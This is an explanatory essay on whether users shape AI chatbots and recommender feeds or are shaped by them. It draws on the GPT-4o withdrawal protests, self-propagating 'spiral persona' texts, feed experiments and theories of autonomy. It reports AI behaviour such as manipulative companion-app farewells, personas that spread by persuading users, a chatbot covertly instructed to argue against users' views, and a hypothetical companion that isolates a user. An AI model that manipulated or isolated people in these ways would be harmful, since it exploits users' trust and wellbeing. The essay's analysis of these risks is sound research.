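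If training makes a model warm, some users become attached to it, and their protests may keep it in service longer. GPT-4o didn't have to want to survive for this to happen. Any quality that makes people defend a product can have the same effect, whether or not it is good for them. The company restored GPT-4o, but according to Wu, a member of its technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and wrote, "I hope it dies soon."

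Still, people can become attached to a product without anyone manipulating them. In 1985, Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe after customers protested against a new one, even though a soft drink can't adapt to the person drinking it. A writer who has spent a year learning how to get good drafts from GPT-4o also has a practical reason to object when OpenAI withdraws it.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest and found both motives. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% of the posts described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks.

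Losing the choice of model also made people angry. Among posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts used such coercive terms, however, and saying that a change was forced is already close to saying that it violated someone's rights.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Many posts gave two reasons.

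Neither collection represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, with an average of almost ten posts each. To classify the posts, Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model people were campaigning for.

A larger sample of posts wouldn't show whether users were shaping the system or it was shaping them, because someone who had always wanted a warm assistant might write exactly the same thing as someone who had come to want one through months of use. Both could also be true. OpenAI trained a model partly on what users approved of, some users became attached to it, and they then persuaded the company to keep it.

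OpenAI could learn more about the reaction by comparing subscription cancellations among users of the models it removed in August 2025. These included GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI had designed for step-by-step reasoning. If equally heavy users of the two models cancelled at the same rate, the loss of a familiar tool would explain much of the reaction. Attachment would be a better explanation if cancellations were concentrated among people who had long personal conversations with GPT-4o.

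Blind comparisons, in which campaigners choose between unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and a newer model, would also help. Campaigners who reliably chose GPT-4o would show that they preferred its replies. Any who couldn't tell the difference must have been attached to something else, such as its name or their history with it.

To find out whether the model had created the preference, researchers would need to randomly assign new users to a warm or a plain model for several months, then let everyone choose between the two. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a friendlier chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship, which suggests that such an effect is plausible.

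### Personas that people copy

Some users try to preserve a chatbot's personality without the company's help. They save text that makes a model take on a particular character again, and some post it for others to use. Adele Lopez collected public examples in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong.

Lopez calls the characters "spiral personas" because many of their writings use spirals and similar mystical imagery. A user has long conversations with a persona and comes to believe it is a being worth protecting. The user and chatbot then produce texts that Lopez calls "seeds" and "spores", which can start such a persona in another conversation or restore an old one. If a stranger pastes one of these texts into a chatbot and posts the result, the cycle can repeat.

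This selection process differs from A/B testing because users do the copying and no company has to choose a winner. Suppose 200 people read a post, 2% of them paste its text into a chatbot, and a quarter of those post a new version. Each post then leads to one more on average, so a small difference in how persuasive the text is would determine whether it spreads or dies out. A persona could therefore become better at getting people to repost it even if neither the chatbot nor its maker intended this.

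Lopez's examples show that people pass such texts around, but not how common this is or how many readers try them. Someone who keeps a persona private, or loses interest after a day, is unlikely to appear in a collection of public posts. Some of the posters may be joking or writing fiction.

The same problem affects Lopez's conclusions about who is vulnerable. Lopez reports that the strongest predictors include heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Lopez was surprised that sexual or romantic role-play wasn't among them, but people who have romantic conversations with chatbots may be less inclined to publish them. To identify risk factors, a researcher would need to compare these users with similar people who used the same chatbot and never became involved.

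CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes more examples, but its author also found them by searching through hundreds or even thousands of Reddit accounts. These examples confirm that the behaviour exists, but they don't show how common it is.

Other writers have questioned the comparison with parasites. *Persona Parasitology* accepts that the comparison can be useful but asks what it predicts and warns that it fails in important ways. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues that Lopez's definition is too narrow and should cover any AI system that uses people merely as a means to its goals. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the effort to collect cases but disputes two of Lopez's central claims.

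The comparison would be more convincing if it led to a successful prediction. For example, researchers could collect successive versions of a persona's text and see whether later ones contain more appeals to share it. They would also need evidence that the people involved are worse off overall.

### Why people don't just leave

A user who dislikes how a product is changing can stop using it, but may lose something they have built up there. A feed has years of data about their tastes, and a chatbot may have stored details about their work and family. Economists call these losses switching costs. If a rival service is worth $10 a month more to someone, but they value the lost history and the effort of moving at $100, they would need to expect to stay with the rival for more than ten months to make the move worthwhile.

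GPT-4o's users faced an unusual version of this problem because OpenAI had withdrawn the model but kept the rest of the service. Users could copy their old conversations to a rival, but for the user who missed Rui, no other model would be Rui. In Wu's collection, only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Perhaps people saw few good alternatives, but those who had happily switched also had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

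Leaving a social media platform can also mean losing touch with other people. Suppose a student would want $50 to give up TikTok for a month while all her friends stayed. By the usual economic measure, TikTok is worth $50 a month to her. But she might also pay $20 for everyone, including herself, to go without it. Compared with a world without TikTok, she is $20 worse off as a user but would be $70 worse off if she alone left, so she keeps using it even though she would prefer that nobody did.

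*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in experiments that offered college students real incentives. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram made students better off. When the researchers included the harm a popular platform does to people who don't use it, the overall effect was negative. Their 2023 working paper reports that "large shares" of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

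The student in the example would count as a success in retention figures because she opens TikTok every day. Her choice to stay is rational, and she may have no difficulty controlling her use. A screen-time limit wouldn't help her much, because she would still miss out on what her friends were doing.

The result may not apply equally to everyone. College students live close together and share much of their social lives online, so being the only one absent may hurt them more than it would a retired person. The trap is probably also weaker for companion chatbots, since the conversations are private and don't involve the user's friends. Chatbot users are more likely to stay because they feel attached and would lose their chat history if they left. Letting people take that history elsewhere could therefore help them, but it would do little for a student whose friends are all still on TikTok.

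### Turning to the law

Users who can't coordinate leaving a platform together can ask a court or government to change the product for everyone. In the United States, people have sued social media companies over features such as endless feeds and notifications. They focus on design partly because federal law gives platforms broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post.

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In July, Meta appealed the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*,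 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The verdict addresses engagement optimization more directly than a warning label would, because the jury had to consider why the companies built their products as they did. But it covers harm to only one person and doesn't specify what Meta or Google should optimize instead. The $6 million is about 20 minutes of revenue for Meta alone, which took in more than $160 billion in 2024. The case matters much more as a guide to the many similar lawsuits than for the money, though the appeals could reduce its influence.

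European regulators can act before a user proves harm in court. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being. In 2024, the European Commission challenged TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people points for watching videos, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently.

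In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the design of TikTok's main app was addictive. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender. Of the measures described here, this comes closest to regulating engagement optimization itself. Such findings are not final, though, and a company can contest them or offer changes.

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This makes resisting the personalized feed much easier, because users can turn it off without losing touch with their friends on the platform. The option helps less when people never find the setting, or switch back because the personalized feed is more entertaining.

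California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and mostly concerns disclosure and safety. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is AI. Companies must also have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break.

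An early version of the bill would also have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed that requirement, so the law leaves companies free to choose the version of a chatbot that brings adults back most often. Disclosure alone is unlikely to prevent attachment. The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial and those campaigning for GPT-4o knew they were talking to an AI.

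China's internet regulator proposed stronger restrictions in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI services. The draft barred companies from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and said that companion services must not obstruct people who want to leave. That last rule could cover the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Companies' legal duties depend on the final text.

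A ban on a design goal would be hard to enforce, because A/B tests can favour versions that make users dependent even if no one intends it. A regulator could instead require the company to disclose which measures it used to choose between versions, and to report what happened to the heaviest users of each version.

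## How to measure which side is steering

A regulator can't tell whether a feed has changed its users by checking how well it matches their tastes. If Lara likes nearly everything on her Netflix home page, the recommender may have learned her tastes, or she may have come to like what it showed her, and the match looks the same either way. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) drew the loop between a user and a recommender in two ways, one with the user supervising the model and one with the model supervising the user, and concluded that both diagrams represent the interaction adequately.

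### A worked example

A made-up example shows what someone would need to measure. Say a user's taste is a point *u* on a line from 0 (only documentaries) to 1 (only reality shows), and the system's recommendations are a point *x* on the same line. At each step, the user moves a fraction *a* of the distance towards the recommendations, and the system moves a fraction *b* of the distance towards the user. The sum *b*·*u* + *a*·*x* stays the same throughout, so the two must meet at

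(*b*·*u*₀ + *a*·*x*₀) / (*a* + *b*)

where *u*₀ and *x*₀ are their starting points. If *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.4, the user starts at 0 and the system starts at 1, they meet at 0.2. The system has done four fifths of the moving. But a system that started at 0.2 and never moved would also end up agreeing with the user at 0.2, and then the user would have done all of it.

Now give each side something else that attracts it. At each step, the system also moves a fraction *c* of the distance towards its own target *g*, such as the shows that keep people subscribed. The user also moves a fraction *d* of the distance back towards a settled preference *h*. The user then comes to rest at

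(*a*·*c*·*g* + *d*(*b* + *c*)·*h*) / (*a*·*c* + *d*(*b* + *c*))

With *c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.05, *g* = 1 and *h* = 0, this is about 0.29, and the recommendations settle at about 0.43.

If *d* is 0, so that the user has no settled preference to return to, the user ends up at the system's target. This happens even though the system still moves towards the user four times as readily as the user moves towards the system:

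| Step | User | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Long run | 1 | 1 |

The system's pull towards its target is weak, but nothing opposes it, so it determines where both the system and the user end up. A researcher who stopped after five steps would see only the system adapting to the user.

Steering is therefore better measured by how far a change in one side's goal moves the point where the other side settles than by how fast each side adapts. When *d* is 0.05, moving the system's target by 1 moves the user by 0.29, while moving the user's settled preference by 1 moves the recommendations by 0.57. Each side steers the other, but the user steers more. When *d* is 0, only the system steers.

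### What the published models assume

Researchers have built more realistic versions of this example that include chance, many items and many users. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that earlier work often covered only half of the loop. Opinion models have focused on how people influence one another and overlooked recommenders, while some recommender models leave out how users change.

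*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) presents an early model of the full loop, with one user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1 and a recommender that offers content from either side. In a typical run, a clear majority of the recommendations eventually come from one side. When the recommender chooses less randomly, it becomes more effective, and the user's opinion becomes more extreme.

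The models differ mainly in how they assume people respond. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reviews several of them. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, people drift towards whatever the system recommends, so engagement rises while their tastes become less diverse. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people move towards content that fits their views and reject content that doesn't. A recommender that knows which kind of content someone likes can easily do well under this model, but Dean and Morgenstern also designed a recommender that disturbs the person's original opinion as little as possible.

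In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, a recommender assumes that users' tastes are fixed, although they are drawn towards what it recommends. Under some conditions, it still learns those tastes correctly. A company therefore can't defend its recommender by pointing to its accurate predictions of what people like, because the recommender may have helped create the tastes it predicts. How much the recommender experiments also matters, because one that mostly repeats what has worked can push users towards opposite extremes.

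Fitting one of these models to real data may not reveal how people actually respond, because different explanations can fit equally well. *Social Physics* gives the same warning about simulated economies, where many combinations of settings can reproduce the same pattern. To choose between explanations, researchers have to change something and see what follows. They have four main ways to do this:

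| Test | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare what two systems would show the same people | What a system adds to their feeds or removes | Whether the difference changes them |
| Send different behaviour to the same system | How far and how fast the system follows a user | Whether a real user would have changed too |
| Withdraw the system | How far people go back without it | Changes that last after it has gone |
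| Give the system another objective | How far people move when its target moves | Slow changes, and changes that reach everyone |

### The same people with a different feed

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a random order.

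The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24). Users wanted to see the chosen tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted to see the chosen political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend longer on the site, so the ranking evidently matched what people did more closely than what they said they wanted.

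Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

This study compared feeds at a single moment, so it can't show whether Twitter's ranking had a lasting effect on users. The ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed used for comparison, because people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed.

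Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on X (formerly Twitter). They compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted were slightly opposed to the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15.

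Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguments are responsible. People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it, and argue with those too. If so, users influence the feed but move it away from what they would choose. The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally, and only 149 participants supplied engagement data they could use to examine it.

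### Different viewers on the same system

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading people towards extreme political videos. Viewing records can't settle this, because they don't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

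One experiment used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them chosen because they watched far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random sidebar video, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

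The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The estimated gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. For comparison, the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

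They also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's preferences change. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user watched. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those for someone who had always been moderate. This would correspond to a *b* of roughly 0.1 in the worked example, since closing a tenth of the remaining gap with each video would leave about 4% of it after 30. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed a measure of this kind called "barrier-to-exit", which is how much effort someone must make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed.

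The experiment is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling far-right viewers further right in early 2023. It provides little evidence about YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce views of borderline content. It also can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions, because it used bots instead of people.

The comparison with real viewing has another weakness. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat what a person went on to watch as that person's own preference, but YouTube was recommending videos to them at the time. If earlier recommendations helped form a taste for far-right videos, the experiment would count that taste as the user's own.

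### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed changes people in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment with 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

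The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had. All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
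| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had no effect because it had already changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Even if they had gone back to a chronological feed after the experiment, the share of their posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never switched.

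In the worked example, this happens when *d* is 0. A user with no settled preference to return to stays where the system left them, so removing the system changes nothing. A researcher who ran only that test would conclude that the system had no influence. This may explain why an earlier study found no detectable effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election.

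But the experiment on X didn't test whether switching the algorithm off reverses the effect of switching it on, because the two results come from different people. Those who had it switched on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, which only 24% of participants used. They were older and more often college-educated than the others. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who reject the default feed may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they want to be in control. The algorithm may also never have changed the views of its regular users. To test reversal directly, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, then switch it off again for a random half of the participants.

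Withdrawing a product can reveal its effect if people return to how they were before they used it. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. If people don't change, the product may have had no influence or a lasting one.

### Giving the system another goal

An experimenter can also keep a system running and change what it optimizes for. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment of this kind, covering roughly 20 million posts. It compared a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, and one that demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. That makes it harder for a company to argue that its users will accept only the most engaging feed. But people can see fewer toxic posts without changing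 their own views, so lower exposure does not show that the feed changed its users.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the change in people. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters took part. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

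This design avoids the problem that, when two sides end in agreement, either could have moved. The chatbot always argued against what each person already thought, so if people moved towards its position, it can't have been because the chatbot was following them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The contrast probably overstates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended, when it would be strongest.

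One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never raised it with 40% of the people it was meant to persuade, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a persuasive message was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many such messages as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more. A typical covert message was also short, with 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

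People who had the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Users can avoid a chatbot that works against them, as the client fish avoid a cleaner that nips, but these users didn't reduce their use while the researchers were paying them.

This is strong evidence that a company can't easily change political opinions by slipping occasional arguments into ordinary chats. It is weaker evidence about engagement optimization, because the chatbot followed one fixed instruction and nobody retrained it based on which arguments worked. It could also argue only when a suitable topic came up, whereas warmth can affect every reply. When Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness for a month, people's stated interest in AI companionship did change. An engagement-optimized chatbot may therefore be much better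 at making people want to talk to it than at changing their minds about economic policy.

### How much power does a platform have?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a single measure of how much a company could change its users. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by any action open to it:

*P* = sup over *f* of the average over users of E[dist(*z*, *z*_*f*)]

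Here *f* is an action, such as releasing a new ranking algorithm, *z* is a user's current data, and *z*_*f* is what that data would be after the action. E is an average over chance, "dist" is the distance between the two, and "sup" picks out the action with the largest effect. The researcher chooses what to measure, such as minutes spent watching a certain kind of video or the length of the videos creators make.

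Suppose a new ranking makes half the users watch six minutes more news a day and the other half six minutes less. The average amount of news watched doesn't change, so comparing averages would show no effect. But each user's viewing has changed by six minutes, so the platform's performative power is at least six minutes.

Nobody can try every action a company might take, but any single measured effect sets a minimum for the company's performative power. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. By this measure, X had the power to change the answers of at least about 5.5% of the people who had been using the chronological feed, give or take the experiment's margin of error. If people click on an item more when it appears at the top of a list, the platform could also change what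 they click by reordering the list. Hardt and colleagues show how to calculate a minimum for performative power from such position effects, so outsiders can use experiments that others have already run.

Hardt and colleagues also use performative power to separate learning from steering. Suppose a company wants to predict what people will watch. On last month's data, model A has an error of 10 and model B an error of 11, so a company that trains on past data will choose A. But once B is running, it makes people's viewing more predictable, and its error falls to 8, while A's stays at 10. A company that compares the two in an A/B test will choose B. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power gains little from this second approach over learning from the data it already has. In their theoretical model, competition and good alternatives reduce a company's power, while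 personalization increases it.

Performative power measures what a company could do, which may be much more than it ever does. The measure also doesn't account for direction, so an accidental change counts as much as one that serves the company's target. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that investigators can also use it to estimate the effect of something a company has already done. That comes closer to measuring steering, but they would still need to know what the company was aiming for. Whether the influence was legitimate is a separate question.

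### Why prediction isn't influence

When experiments are impossible, researchers often look at which side changes first. One common method, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks whether the feed's past helps to predict the user's next move better than the user's own past does alone. Transfer entropy asks a similar question without assuming that the relationship is a straight line. It measures how much uncertainty about the user's next move disappears once the feed's past is known:

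*T* = H(*u*ₜ₊₁ | *u*ₜ) − H(*u*ₜ₊₁ | *u*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

H is uncertainty in bits, *u*ₜ is what the user does on day *t*, and *x*ₜ is what the feed shows. Longer histories can replace the single day.

Both methods can go wrong when something unmeasured affects both sides. For example, the news each day might be about either politics or sport, with equal chances, and a feed might cover it the same day. A user who never looks at the feed hears the news from colleagues and reads about it the next day. The user's past reading doesn't help predict tomorrow's, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Today's feed predicts tomorrow's reading perfectly and removes that uncertainty. The transfer entropy from the feed to the user is therefore one bit, the highest possible value here, although the feed has no influence on the user. The transfer entropy in the other direction is zero, so an analyst would conclude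 that the feed was driving the user.

Researchers can correct for a common cause they have measured, but with feeds they often don't know about it. A holiday, an election or a widely discussed new series may change both what people want and what the system promotes, with different delays.

These methods can also miss real influence. They rely on one side moving before the other, so they can't detect steady steering. In the worked example with *d* at 0.05, the user ends up at 0.29 and the recommendations at 0.43, and neither moves after that. Because nothing varies, the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though the system is still holding the user away from a settled preference of 0.

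Measures of prediction are still useful for deciding what to test. If changes in a feed regularly come before changes in its users, an experiment is worth running.

### What outsiders can't see

Most of these studies come from researchers without access to a platform's internal records, which limits what they can measure. Hosseinmardi and colleagues knew which videos people had watched but not which ones YouTube had offered them. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, but only 599 ran it at the end of the study. For most of the others, the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. X could also have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling the researchers.

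To measure steering, an outsider would need a full record of the feedback loop, the score the company was optimizing at the time, and the results of its A/B tests. Someone would also have to ask users repeatedly what they wanted, because the records show only what people did.

Randomly assigning individual users to different feeds also misses some influences, even with full access. A platform usually trains one model on everybody's behaviour, so if one group's clicks change the model, the other group's recommendations may change too. Creators also adapt to what the main algorithm rewards, and their posts then appear in the chronological feeds used for comparison. Researchers can't detect an influence by comparing the two groups if it affects both equally.

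A platform could reduce this problem by assigning whole countries to different objectives for a year, with a separate model for each, and tracking everyone who started, including those who quit. That would show how much users change when the company changes its objective. To measure how much users steer the system, researchers could change some users' tastes from outside the platform, for example by giving a random group a free course on documentary film, and see how much their recommendations change in response.

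## When a changed preference is still the user's own

Proof that a product changed what people want doesn't establish whether the change was objectionable. A good piano teacher and a slot machine both change what people want, and the teacher might have the larger effect.

Nora, a hypothetical user, used to spend two or three evenings a week with friends. A year after downloading a companion chatbot, she would rather stay in and talk to it. In this example, the chatbot caused the change. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide whether a preference like this is the person's own, mostly as theories of personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes autonomy as living by one's own reasons and motives, free of manipulation.

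### Approval before and after

People are often poor judges of changes they haven't been through. Someone bored by opera might refuse to become an opera lover and miss a great deal. This is a problem with judging Nora's changed preferences by what she would have said before she downloaded the app. If someone had described her future evenings to her then, she would probably have been appalled.

Relying on earlier approval can also hold people to wishes they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant must always follow her first instruction, she can never change her mind.

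Suppose we ask Nora now instead, and she says she is glad she found the chatbot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a condition of this kind, which they call reflective endorsement. They judge the person's whole history with the system, τ, by the preferences the person has at the end, θ_T. The system is acceptable only if

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where *D* is the person's dissatisfaction on looking back and ε is the most that the designers will tolerate. This allows for people who hate learning something and are later glad they did. The trouble is that the chatbot helped produce θ_T, so it could meet the condition by making Nora easier to satisfy.

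Looking for regret has the same weakness. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026) includes a rubric for finding conversations in which an AI distorted someone's values. The rubric excludes cases where the AI helped a person articulate values they already held, or where the person's values changed because the AI corrected a factual mistake. It also separates regret about adopting someone else's values from regret about an action that merely turned out badly. These distinctions are sensible, and regret is useful evidence when people express it. But Nora has none, and people will feel less regret the more thoroughly a system has changed them.

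### Wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person acts freely when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Nora wants to open the app. If she also wholeheartedly wants to be moved by that desire rather than her others, she meets Frankfurt's standard. He was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

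Frankfurt's theory works well for someone who opens the app every night while wishing they would call a friend. It works less well for Nora, who approves of her desire. If a desire needs her approval to count as her own, her approval seems to need further approval, and so on without end. Frankfurt later suggested that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with their motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This answer is awkward here because a soothing companion may be very good at removing restlessness.

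The higher-order desire can also be the suspect one. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to stop having such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's approach favours her wish to be obedient, yet her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more truly hers. Similarly, if a chatbot often told Nora that sociable people are shallow, she might come to approve of staying in and regard missing her friends as a weakness.

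Disapproval can mislead too, because people disapprove of many traits that are clearly their own. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister calls this "authentic alienation" and argues that endorsement theories have difficulty with it. If Nora were a little ashamed of preferring the chatbot, the preference could still be her own.

### How the preference came about

John Christman answers by looking at the desire's history. His conditions, quoted by Mele (2020) in *History and Personal Autonomy*, count a desire as autonomous only if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this historical element a crucial advance on Frankfurt.

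To apply the test, someone could use records to show Nora how her preference developed. She probably wouldn't mind learning that the chatbot was good company when she was tired and remembered to ask about her sister's operation. She might mind a lot if she learned that it hinted at a secret whenever she was about to go out, and that the company kept this version because it retained more users. The test can therefore give different verdicts for two people who feel the same today, which seems right. A company could also run this test on real users.

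But the chatbot has already changed Nora by the time she reads the records, and she may be fond enough of it to forgive whatever they show. Defenders of historical theories reply that her reflection must also be free of distorting influences. This brings back the original problem of deciding which influences distort. The test can also be too strict. Read literally, it would mean that a pianist's love of music isn't her own because she fought every lesson as a child.

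Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, uses the term "adaptive preference" for a want that someone has adjusted to what they can get. *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, opens with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would say the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster objects that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

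Something similar could happen to Nora. She turns down a dozen invitations from friends so she can stay in with the chatbot, they stop asking, and she decides that they were never much fun. The chatbot would then have helped cut her off from her friends and, as a result, would seem better to her by comparison.

Adapting can also be sensible. Someone who can't leave the house because of illness might deliberately learn to enjoy a chatbot's company. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't condemn it. Colburn thinks Elster never draws a principled line between the two kinds of adapting, and offers one. For him, an influence is covert if it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. The audience want ice cream and think it's because ice cream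 is nice. If they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason for wanting it or disown the craving. The fox is in the same position, but the person who is ill knows why they turned to the chatbot and can go on enjoying it.

This is the clearest of the historical tests, but passing it doesn't show that a preference is the user's own. Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient. A lot of influence is open. People know that companies design notifications to bring them back, and they pick up the phone anyway. Costella raises a different doubt in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, about whether autonomy is the right test of an adaptive preference's rationality at all.

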